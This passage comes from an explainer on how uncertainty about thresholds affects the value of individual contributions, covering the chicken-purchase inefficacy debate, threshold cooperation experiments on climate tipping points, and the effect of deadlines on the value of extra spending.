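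Moorhouse took up the question again in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), using a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato that has no threshold in it. The problem has some underlying chance p of being solved by default, and a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a fixed amount c. The gain in probability is then c × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to nothing when success is almost certain or almost impossible. If people are unsure about p, the expected gain is

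c × [m(1 − m) − variance of p]

where m is their average estimate of p. With m held fixed, uncertainty can only reduce the gain.

One of his examples is a campaign for a bill in a city council. If the members are undecided and the odds are even, m is 50%, the variance is zero and a unit of effort gains 0.25 × c. But suppose the members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, and the campaigners don't know what the decision is. If p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, m is still 50%, but the gain is only 0.09 × c, almost two-thirds less.

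This doesn't conflict with Cotton-Barratt's reply, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. In the table, widening the belief around 2,000 also raises the chance that others solve the problem without the donor from zero to about 20%, and effort is worth more when success is possible. In the council example, the overall chance of success stays at 50%. Moorhouse is cautious about applying the newer model generally, because effort shifts the odds by vastly different amounts in different problems. He was also struck by how small the penalty usually is. He thinks that whether humanity achieves a very good future is probably close to settled one way or the other, yet his own estimates reduce the value of effort on it by only about 60%.

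### Where the smooth curve fails

A log-uniform belief is a description of ignorance, and sometimes people know things that rule it out. Cotton-Barratt discusses several such cases.

Uncertainty smooths the expected payoff less when a project requires a known minimum amount of work. Suppose a project consists of a puzzle of unknown difficulty followed by a routine task known to take 1,000 units of work. If the puzzle's difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 10,000 units, any doubling of total work that ends at or below 1,000 units adds nothing to the chance of success. The doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 75 percentage points, because it covers the routine task and all but the hardest versions of the puzzle. The next two doublings add 12 and 9 points, so returns become roughly logarithmic again only once the total is well past the minimum.

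Cotton-Barratt's counterexample in the comments on Kwa's post was COVID-19 vaccines, whose distribution had a minimum cost of this kind. He added that a small early investment can still be worth making if it draws in later spending, which might restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. That argument did not apply to COVID-19, because far more money was obviously going to follow regardless of what the first million or two achieved.

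A slow but reliable method, if one exists, puts a ceiling on the difficulty. Suppose brute force would solve the running example with exactly 10,000 units, and there is a 60% chance that a quicker method exists, which would require an amount distributed log-uniformly between 100 and 10,000 units. Each doubling between 100 and 5,000 then adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of success. The last doubling, from 5,000 to 10,000, adds about 49, because it also covers the 40% chance that only brute force works. A funder who judged the last doubling by the earlier ones would undervalue it by a factor of more than five.

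Finally, the problem may have no solution. In both the log-uniform and Pareto models, enough effort always succeeds. If there is a 20% chance that the running example is impossible, and the threshold is otherwise log-uniform between 100 and 10,000, the first doubling of effort adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 15. The gap grows with each failure, because failure is also evidence that the problem is impossible. After 1,000 units without success, the chance that it is impossible has risen to 33%, and the next doubling has a 20% chance of success instead of 30%. After 5,000 units without success, the next doubling has a 38% chance of success, whereas in the simple model it is certain to succeed.

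## Whether a small contribution can be valued by its average effect

When the threshold is uncertain, a small contribution to an all-or-nothing problem has a small chance of achieving something large. Philosophers have debated similar reasoning about buying a chicken, casting a vote or going for a drive. One purchase almost never changes how many chickens farmers raise, but millions of purchases together do. If the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect of all of them, a shopper can ignore the thresholds and divide the total effect by the number of purchases, and a donor could do the same with donations.

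### Every twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends this shortcut for "triggering cases", in which most acts change nothing but a few set off a large change. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Each time customers have bought another 25, the butcher orders another crate, and the farm raises 25 more chickens. In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

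1. The number of chickens ordered changes only at certain totals, spaced T purchases apart.
2. Each change is about T chickens. A butcher who ordered fewer would run out, and one who ordered more would be left with rotting stock.
3. A shopper has no idea where the day's total will fall between two of these triggers. Every position is therefore equally likely, and the chance of making a difference is 1 in T.
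4. The expected effect of buying a chicken is (1/T) × T, or one chicken, which is also the average effect.

Because T cancels out, the shopper doesn't need to know it.

Kagan shows that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whether or not the shopper is the 25th customer. Suppose 67 customers buy a chicken each, so the butcher orders two crates. If the 50th customer had walked past, the next one would have become the 50th and the butcher would still have ordered two, so none of the 67 made a difference. If exactly 75 customers buy, all of them make a difference, because 74 purchases would have led to two crates instead of three. If the shopper has no reason to think that any remainder is more likely than another when the total is divided by 25, the chance of an exact multiple is 1 in 25, and the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

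Kagan also describes how the argument can fail. In his example, a well-informed group phones the shopper and proves that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper's purchase would make 67, so its expected effect is zero. He thinks such cases are rare because normally "the phone call simply does not come".

### Confidence that the trigger is far away

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to be in nearly the same position as someone who has had the call. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the rest for heat. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning would suggest that each purchase has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000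 extra shirts. But a purchase triggers them only if other people buy exactly 18,000 that month, and the chance of that is far lower than 1 in 5,000.

Suppose other people's purchases follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. One purchase then adds about 0.00000006 of a T-shirt to expected production. A bell curve probably understates the chance of surprises. But even with a 1% chance that the shirts catch on and sales fall anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000, one purchase adds only about 0.005 of a T-shirt.

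Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers at every link. For example, wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants. He says the buffers' reliability matters more than their size, since a small gap between usual sales and the next trigger is enough if people can count on it. He compares the shopper to a voter who knows that one candidate has a solid lead. Price changes may not affect production either, because many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get.

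### Buffers that sellers restock

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) reply with two imaginary grocery stores. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell and wastes the surplus. If expected sales fall by ten, both stores order ten fewer. The supermarket in *two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism* works the same way. It stocks 110 steaks and expects to sell about 100, but reduces its stock if too many go unsold.

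This shows that waste doesn't have to weaken the effect of a purchase. It doesn't resolve the T-shirt case, because Richard prints the same 20,000 whatever happens within his usual range. Isaacs and colleagues address that case with evidence about actual markets, citing an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because extra demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy less. The effects of the million purchases add up to that total, so they can't all be smaller than 0.76. A purchase with almost no effect would have to be unusual in some way. A million extra purchases in a week would be fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand chickens' worth of meat a week. It would be strange if the first of the million had almost no effect and the later ones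 had a large one.

The same reasoning applies to signals that get lost along the supply chain. If only 10% of retailers' order changes reached the wholesaler, and only 10% of wholesalers' changes reached the farm, one purchase would have a hundredth of its full effect. But a million purchases would also have only a hundredth of their full effect, and the evidence shows that they have much more.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, explain how a tiny price change can affect production even if most farmers ignore it. Competition keeps the least profitable producers close to leaving the industry, so a slightly lower price can push one of them out. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, however, describes attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference as unsuccessful or at best inconclusive.

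### Everyone who would act for the same reason

Buffers are reliable only if total purchases are predictable. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) points out that social movements make purchases less predictable. Someone considering giving up chicken for moral reasons should expect the same reasons to persuade other people, but can't be sure how many.

In the T-shirt example, sales would reach the trigger only with about 3,000 more buyers than usual. If only 500 people would buy a shirt to increase production, they can't succeed even together, so each of them would do well not to bother. If 10,000 people would, they can succeed, and none of them can be very confident that sales will stay below the trigger.

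This reply removes much of the apparent conflict between what is best for one person and what is best for the group, but it doesn't show that each person's expected effect equals the average. A buyer still has to estimate how many of the 10,000 will act, and people who have never acted before may not start this month. It also doesn't follow that all of them should act. In an abstract for PhilEvents' *The Ethics of Inefficacy* (2025), the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh notes that the best outcome is sometimes for some people to cooperate while others don't. For example, an extra volunteer may add nothing to a campaign that already has all the volunteers it needs.

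### The condition on beliefs

Isaacs and colleagues state exactly what the averaging step needs. Write P(n) for the probability that other people buy n chickens, and f(n) for the expected number that farmers raise when people buy n in total. The expected effect of one more purchase is

Σ P(n) × [f(n + 1) − f(n)]

If every total from a to b − 1 is equally likely, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

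[f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a)

This is the average effect over the range from a to b. It doesn't matter whether f is smooth or has large, uneven steps, because the smoothing comes from uncertainty about the total. In the previous section, the smoothing came from a log-uniform belief about the threshold.

For the butcher's crates, the expected effect equals the average if and only if there is a 1 in 25 chance that other people's purchases fall one short of a trigger. The expected effect can be close to the average even if some totals of other people's purchases are more likely than others. The table shows the expected number of extra chickens from one purchase if beliefs about other people's purchases follow a bell curve.

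| Standard deviation, in chickens | Best guess is one short of a trigger | Best guess is halfway between two such totals |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Once the standard deviation reaches half the distance between triggers, the result is within 2% of the average wherever the best guess lies. The top row applies to Richard's customers, since a standard deviation of 500 is a tenth of his 5,000-shirt step.

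For uneven steps, Isaacs and colleagues prove a lower limit:

effect of one purchase ≥ average effect of N purchases − b × t

Here t is roughly the highest probability that the total falls within any range of N chickens, and b is an upper limit on the average effect of N consecutive purchases, wherever they start. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 10 million chickens around US consumption of 9.6 billion a year. With N at one million, t is 0.04, and b is set at 2. One purchase then adds at least 0.76 − 0.08 = 0.68 chickens. The effect could be close to zero only if national consumption were known with a standard deviation far below 10 million.

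The calculation also assumes that the position of the triggers is unrelated to how much people buy. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* explains how this can fail. A shopper might know neither the level of sales nor the position of the trigger, but believe that the producer has set the trigger well above expected sales. So for the calculation to work, the shopper has to be uncertain about the distance between total sales and the trigger. Hedden thinks such a link between triggers and sales is unlikely for chicken, where many producers operate independently.

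Hedden thinks that merely knowing buffers exist does not defeat Kagan's argument. That would take detailed evidence about where the triggers are and how many others will act, which even industry experts lack for long-run chicken production. Voters often have such evidence because they know the voting rule and can read the polls, so the expected effect of a vote in a lopsided election can be far below the average. Better information can also raise the estimate. Someone who learns exactly how many chickens other people will buy has a 24 in 25 chance of finding that one more purchase changes nothing, and a 1 in 25 chance of finding that it adds 25 chickens.

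In a later talk at the University of Toronto, Budolfson noted agreement in the newer replies that no single analysis fits every case. The models that show a real effect for some votes and purchases show almost none for others. The remaining dispute about any particular case is mostly factual and concerns how much people know about the total and the triggers.

### Outcomes without a sharp trigger

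The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that every such case has triggers. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) recounts her version of a well-known example. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to share among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. All the pints together would relieve the men, but one pint gives each man only one more drop, which seems too little to change how he feels. Nefsky argues that if no sharp line separates one degree of thirst from the next, a single pint has no chance of moving the men across one.

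Kagan's answer uses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds an imperceptible amount of current. After each switch is flipped, the victim is asked, "Are you in pain?" If no switch changed the answer, it would still be "no" after the thousandth, when the victim is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference. Nefsky objects that this is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. She regards the paradox as an unsolved puzzle that can't serve as a proof.

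Hedden does not rely on a sharp line between "painful" and "not painful". Two states can differ slightly in how painful they are even if the victim can't tell them apart, and the small differences must add up to the large one. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) similarly holds that a fish population's "healthy ability to replenish" is a vague description of something that changes by degrees. If the benefit rises gradually, an expected-value estimate doesn't need a triggering point. Hedden allows that some pairs of outcomes may be neither better, worse nor exactly equal, in which case ordinary expected value is not enough and the decision rule has to change. These points matter little for a bill or an election, which has a definite point of success.

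Emissions raise a different difficulty, because the total keeps growing. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, considers a car trip that pushes emissions over a harmful threshold. Without the trip, other people's emissions would have crossed the threshold a fraction of a second later. The philosopher John Broome replies that in a chaotic atmosphere even that short a delay could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so the two cancel out.

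She accepts one exception, which is that each drive made a difference if emissions peak exactly as they reach a threshold, but she considers this very unlikely. A small chance doesn't by itself put the expected harm below the average, though. If people are unsure where emissions will peak and the thresholds are far apart, the chance of peaking exactly at one is small, but the harm at each threshold may be correspondingly large.

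### A donor to a campaign far short of its target

Suppose the campaign in the running example needs exactly 500 units of $1 million each and has raised 100. Success is worth $1 billion, so each of the missing 400 units does $2.5 million of good on average. A donor with one unit wants to know whether to expect their contribution to do that much good.

The donation changes the outcome only if everyone else's donations total at least 499 but less than 500. Its value therefore depends on what the final total would be without it, and a large shortfall today matters only as evidence about that total.

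| Belief about the final total without the donation | Chance of being decisive | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 500 | 1 in 400 | $2.5 million |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 900 | 1 in 800 | $1.25 million |
| 95% likely to stay below 200, otherwise anywhere from 200 to 700 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Certain to stay below 200 | 0 | $0 |

In the top row, the average over the missing units is exactly right. In the second row, the donor should average over a range of 800 units, since the campaign may overshoot. The bottom two rows cover donors who know that the campaign will probably end far short. For them, the average of $2.5 million is at least 25 times too high, and they should give elsewhere.

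*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) discusses a small case of the same kind, taken from Nefsky. A vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Three people, who have $5, $10 and a quarter, want to feed two starving hikers. The first two can buy three bars with their $15, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. At the average price, the quarter is worth a sixteenth of a bar, but its owner can see that it will buy nothing. Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a person's reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefits, which favours campaigns with a real prospect of success over symbolic gestures.

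The donor's position improves if the target itself is uncertain. With the previous section's log-uniform threshold between 100 and 10,000 units, one more unit does about $1.08 million of expected good even if everyone else will certainly stop at 200. A research problem of unknown difficulty can therefore meet the condition even when everyone knows how much others will spend, while a campaign with a fixed target can't. (Uncertainty about the target may also change how much other people give.)

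Finally, the donation has to add to the total. Venkatesh uses "pre-emption" for the opposite case, where someone else does the same thing if one person doesn't act. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, for example, a household that cuts its emissions may only free up permits for firms. If a large funder has promised to cover whatever the campaign still lacks, the donor's $1 million saves the funder $1 million without making success more likely. The good it does then depends on how the funder spends the money it saved.

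## How an uncertain threshold changes cooperation

An uncertain threshold can work in a single donor's favor, because each extra unit contributed has some chance of being decisive. This reasoning assumes everyone else's effort is fixed. When several parties share the cost of solving a problem, the same uncertainty can make all of them contribute less.

### Why a known threshold holds people together

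Suppose ten countries can together finish the running example. The total stands at 100 units, each further unit costs $1 million, and a solution is worth $1 billion, or $100 million to each country. If everyone knows that the threshold is 500 and each country plans to give 40 units, a country that gives 39 saves $1 million but loses $100 million. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country would pay for all 400 units by itself. The countries only have to coordinate, since each wants to pay if it expects the others to.

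Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 300 and 700 units. The ten countries as a group should contribute 700, because each unit above 300 adds 1/400 to the chance of success, which is worth $2.5 million to the group. But a country pays $1 million for each unit it contributes and receives only $250,000 of that benefit. Each country therefore does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and the problem stays unsolved. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is best for each party but leaves all of them worse off than if they had all contributed.

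Cooperation can work even when the exact threshold is unknown. If the range of possible thresholds is W units wide, a country that drops its last unit saves $1 million but loses $100 million / W in expected benefit. A country therefore gains nothing by holding back when W is 100 or less, for example if the threshold lies between 450 and 550.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked out this argument for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In his model, each of N countries chooses an amount of cuts q, at a cost of c × q² / 2. Every unit that anyone cuts gives each country a benefit b from slower gradual warming, and each country loses a further amount X if the total, Q, falls short of a catastrophic threshold. Let F(Q) again be the probability that the threshold lies at or below Q, and f(Q) the slope of that curve. A country acting alone makes cuts until the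 cost of the next unit equals its own benefit:

c × q = b + X × f(Q)

If the countries acted as one, they would count everyone's benefit:

c × q = N × [b + X × f(Q)]

A wide range of possible thresholds makes f(Q) small, so a country acting alone behaves almost as if there were no catastrophe to avoid. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect if the threshold is known and the parties care only about averages, because they then respond to an expected loss as they would to a certain loss of the same size.

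Even a known threshold isn't always enough. In Barrett's example with 20 countries, b and c equal to 1 and a threshold of 600, avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once X reaches 50. It is an equilibrium only once X reaches 421, because a country that gives up on the threshold still enjoys the gradual benefits of the others' cuts. If the threshold could be anywhere from 550 to 650, complete safety is worthwhile for the group from 78 but is an equilibrium only from 3,150. (Barrett's paper prints 9,923 for the last figure, which looks like an error. At 32.5 units each, a country that drops its last unit saves about 31.5 and adds a hundredth of X to its expected loss, so holding back stops paying at 3,150.)

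### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Milinski and colleagues tested a known threshold in 2008, in an experiment that Barrett re-analyses. Ten groups of six students played, each student starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without communicating. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90% chance of losing it all. A player who gave nothing would keep €4 on average if the group failed, whereas everyone would have kept €20 if each had given a fair share of €20. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Milinski's team also tested 50% and 10% risks of loss, and most groups failed overall, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game.

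Barrett attributes the failure to the ban on communication. He argues that the group should succeed easily with a treaty. If one player walked out, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them, leaving the largest gap that the player who left would still find worth filling. That player would then pay €36 instead of €20.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let the players communicate. They recruited 400 students and ran four versions of a game, each with ten groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend, plus €20 set aside to cover losses, and could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Before buying, the players made nonbinding proposals for the group's target and nonbinding pledges of their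 own contributions.

When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the other two, one player gave far less than promised. When the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought too few to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups had no chance, and the highest chance among the others was 20%.

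When the threshold was uncertain, the players proposed a higher average target than when it was known (166 chips compared with 152), but they fell far short of it, contributing only 77 chips compared with 151. Four in five gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in fifty when the threshold was known.

### Where cooperation breaks down

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. In this game, the players should be able to coordinate only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

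X / (cost of an expensive chip − the buyer's own benefit) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips

To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, kept the known threshold and the 100-to-200 range from their earlier study and added three narrower ranges. Each version again had ten groups of ten. The table shows what the last expensive chip, which costs €1, is worth when the group is aiming for complete safety.

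| Threshold | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the group | Average group total | Groups avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | €150.50 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 154 | 4 for certain, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 117 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 113 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 77 | 1 with a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down at the level of uncertainty the formula predicted. When the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, the groups went from frequent success to complete failure, even though the expected threshold stayed at 150 and the last chip was still worth eight times as much to the group as it cost.

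The theory was less accurate about how much people give. It predicts that players beyond the dividing line buy nothing, but they bought between 77 and 117 chips per group on average. Many of them compromised by buying all ten of their cheap chips and none of the expensive ones.

Fear of a large loss seems to raise contributions somewhat, even when the threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had another ten groups of ten play without any threshold, so that chips brought only the €0.05 benefit to each member. These groups bought 49 chips on average, against 77 with the uncertain threshold, although self-interested players should buy none in either case. This increase helps little with an all-or-nothing problem, because the extra 28 chips almost never brought a group within reach of the threshold. Distrust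 of the other players or resignation was the main motive for 30% of those who faced the uncertain threshold, and for none of those who knew where it was.

### Warnings that narrow the range

If uncertainty breaks cooperation, better information might restore it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in Australia, with ten groups of six playing each version of the game. Much as in Milinski's game, players started with $40 and gave up to $4 in each of ten rounds. But if their group failed, they were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, rather than facing a 90% chance of losing all of it. They could also make proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. In two versions, a surprise announcement halfway through narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

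| Threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning made no clear difference. The narrower one raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be chance. Even after the narrower warning, most groups aimed for the expected threshold of $120, which left them with a 50% chance of losing. Complete safety required $22 per player instead of $20, and only two groups contributed that much.

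The fall from 90% to 42% happened mostly because the problem became harder, not because cooperation failed. By the researchers' calculation, when the threshold could be anywhere up to $240, a group acting as one would have stopped at about $107 because complete safety cost too much. That would have given it a 44% chance of reaching the threshold. Purely self-interested players would have given about $11 between them. Groups actually gave $101 on average, so people cooperated almost fully. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that threshold uncertainty does less damage in repeated games than in single-round ones. Players in a repeated game can see whether others are keeping their promises, though the studies also differ in other ways.

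A warning may also reveal that a problem is harder than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026) with 750 people recruited online, using 25 groups of five for each version of the game. Each player had 40 tokens. When the threshold was 100, every group reached it. When it could be anywhere from 50 to 150, 80% of groups still gave at least 100, and average contributions did not differ significantly.

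Only 64% of groups reached a higher known threshold of 150. Groups had less to gain from coordinating at this level, because a player who gave a fair share kept 10 tokens instead of the 20 kept at the lower threshold, while a player who gave nothing in a group that failed was left with 4. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% of groups gave 150.

The groups that received a warning started with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They gave much more from then on, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150, which was not clearly better than the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. The warning left them little time, because a group on course for 100 tokens had given 50 by the halfway point and could reach 150 only if all five players gave the maximum in every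 remaining round.

### How far the games carry over

These games lasted about an hour, and students and online volunteers played them for a few tens of euros, dollars or pounds. The players had equal endowments and knew the exact range of possible thresholds. Governments, by contrast, differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, can threaten one another with sanctions, and rarely agree on the odds. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to match the size of the endowments or the width of the range to real climate policy, and urge caution in applying their results to it.

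Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an uncertain threshold also reduced cooperation when players had unequal endowments or didn't know the odds, so those differences seem to matter less than one might expect. But Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed older threshold experiments and found that contributions fell only when the range of possible thresholds became much wider, while moderate increases had no significant effect.

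The percentages shouldn't be applied elsewhere, because how far uncertainty must shrink before people act depends on the payoffs. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest it may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value. In the running example, the dividing line is a range of 100 units, or 10% either side of 500. If a solution were worth twice as much to each country, it would be 200 units.

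### Other people's effort is not a constant

Moorhouse's formula for the value of a contribution starts from the effort that everyone else will make and holds it fixed. If others respond to beliefs about the threshold, or to the contribution itself, the gain in the chance of success from an extra e units is instead

F(s₁ + e) − F(s₀)

where s₀ is the total that others reach without the contribution and s₁ is the total they reach with it.

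Suppose the ten countries face a threshold anywhere from 300 to 700, and an outside donor is considering giving 100 units. If the donor assumes that the countries will bring the total to 500, as they would with a known threshold, the donation appears to raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which would be worth $250 million. If the countries give nothing, the donation takes the total from 100 to 200 and achieves nothing. If the threshold were known to be 500, the countries would probably solve the problem anyway, and the donation would mostly save them money.

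The chip game shows how large the error can be. Groups bought 151 chips when the threshold was known. Someone who assumed they would buy as many when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 would predict a 51% chance of success, but the groups' chance averaged 0.7%. That person would also expect 20 extra chips from outside to raise the chance by 20 percentage points. An average group bought only 77 chips when the threshold was uncertain, so 20 more would have left it at 97, still below the lowest possible threshold.

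Information about the threshold can therefore be worth more than direct work on the problem. If research narrowed the range from 300–700 units to 450–550, the countries could coordinate on 550 and be certain of solving the problem. If the research instead showed that the threshold was above 1,100 units, each country's share of the cost would exceed its $100 million benefit, and coordination would fail even without uncertainty.

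Another option is to change the payoffs so that those who hold back are penalized wherever the threshold lies. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Helping to set up such a penalty could do more than paying for some of the missing units, because the penalty changes what everyone else contributes.

This analysis assumes that each party counts only its own share of the benefit. A donor who cares equally about everyone would value the last unit in the ten-country example at $2.5 million and would pay $1 million for it, so a group of such donors would not face a prisoner's dilemma. They would still have to predict what less impartial parties will do, such as the governments and companies that control most of the effort on problems like climate change.

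## What a deadline does to the value of a doubling

As long as people keep adding 20 units a year to the running example, extra money only makes the solution arrive sooner. With a deadline, it can also determine whether the solution arrives in time to be useful.

Let the value of getting the solution at time t be v(t). With a hard deadline, v drops to zero on a certain date. For example, a forecast of Tuesday's storm has no value if it is ready on Wednesday. With a soft deadline, v drops but stays above zero, as with a flood wall that is finished too late for this year's rains but still protects against next year's. Either kind of deadline is movable if somebody can change the date, as when negotiators extend their talks. Even without a deadline, v may decline steadily, because each year of delay loses a year of benefits.

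If extra effort brings the solution forward from t₂ to t₁, the gain is v(t₁) − v(t₂). If v declines steadily, this gain is speed-up value, and every bit of extra effort adds some. With a hard deadline, the gain is zero unless the deadline falls between the two dates.

### Bringing a solution forward

Write r(n) for what everyone else spends in year n, as opposed to R, the total so far. If they would have reached the threshold in year n, an extra dollar today means they reach it one dollar sooner. At that year's pace, a dollar takes 1/r(n) of a year. Cotton-Barratt therefore values the dollar at B(n)/r(n), where B(n) is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier. Since nobody knows the year of success, he weights each year by its probability p(n):

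speed-up value of a dollar = Σ p(n) × B(n) / r(n)

In the running example, one extra unit brings the solution forward by a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. If each year of having the solution is worth $50 million, that unit does $2.5 million of good. If the budget stays flat and the benefit keeps the same present value, this figure is the same whether the threshold is 500 units or 5,000. But if annual spending has grown to 200 units by the year of success, an extra unit brings the solution forward by less than two days.

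The extra dollar also saves somebody else a dollar at the end. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a second benefit, discounted for the wait and for how well that person is likely to use the money. He thinks including this benefit rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

His example is nuclear fusion. He takes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time people have invested 100 times as much as they have so far. Spreading that chance evenly over the doublings gives

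0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22 of good per dollar

The growth rate of spending does not appear in this formula. Faster growth brings success closer, but it also means that a dollar buys less time in the year of success, and the two effects roughly cancel.

### Tipping the outcome in time

Now suppose the threshold is 500 units, which others will reach in 20 years, and a donor can add 20 units today. The solution is worth $1 billion if it meets a hard deadline.

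| Deadline | Without the donation | With the donation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, each year sooner worth $50 million | Solved in year 20 | Solved in year 19 | $50 million |
| 15 years | Missed, at 400 units | Missed, at 420 units | Nothing |
| 19½ years | Missed, at 490 units | Met | $1 billion |
| 25 years | Met in year 20 | Met in year 19 | Nothing |

This leaves out the money that others save. If the deadline is soft and a late solution is still worth $300 million, the gain in the third row falls to $700 million.

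In a comment on Moorhouse's post, Cotton-Barratt wrote that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution forward, rather than solving a problem that would otherwise never be solved. He said the main exceptions are problems that must be solved by a particular time. The obvious case is a protective technology that has to be ready before a dangerous one, although uncertainty about when the dangerous one will arrive may smooth the payoff again. Moorhouse agreed that it is often right to think of extra work as speeding up the solution, and added that this speed-up can make the value of extra work smooth even when people know the threshold exactly.

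The value of a speed-up and the value of meeting a deadline can differ greatly. Suppose fusion had a hard deadline ten years away and spending on it grew by 3% a year. Total spending would reach about $225 billion by the deadline, and an extra dollar would do $22 of good only if meeting the deadline were worth about $45 trillion, or 45 years of fusion's benefits. A speed-up estimate is therefore a poor substitute for a deadline estimate, even when all other assumptions are the same.

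### Twice the budget, less than twice the effort

The chance of success by a deadline depends on the cumulative effort by that date, which a doubled annual budget does not double. The number of doublings it buys is

log₂(1 + share of the deadline total that people have yet to spend)

The table applies this to the running example, with the log-uniform threshold between 100 and 10,000 units (15.1 percentage points per full doubling).

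| Years to deadline | Total by then | Total with budget doubled | Doublings | Added chance, in points | Budget multiple for a full doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 160 | 220 | 0.46 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 300 | 500 | 0.74 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 900 | 0.85 | 12.8 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 0.93 | 14.0 | 2.1 |

With three years left, a doubled budget adds less than half of what a full doubling would. With twenty years left, it adds about five-sixths. The shortfall is smaller in a young field. If a field's cumulative spending doubles every year, seven-eighths of its total three years from now has yet to be spent, so doubling its budgets over those years adds 0.91 of a doubling.

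A near deadline makes doubling a budget less effective but can make each extra unit of work more valuable. If success is again worth $1 billion, doubling the budget for three years costs $60 million and is worth $69 million. Doubling it for twenty years costs $400 million and is worth only $128 million, because by then others will have done much of the easier work. This comparison assumes that rushed work achieves as much per unit as unhurried work.

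### Work that has to happen in order

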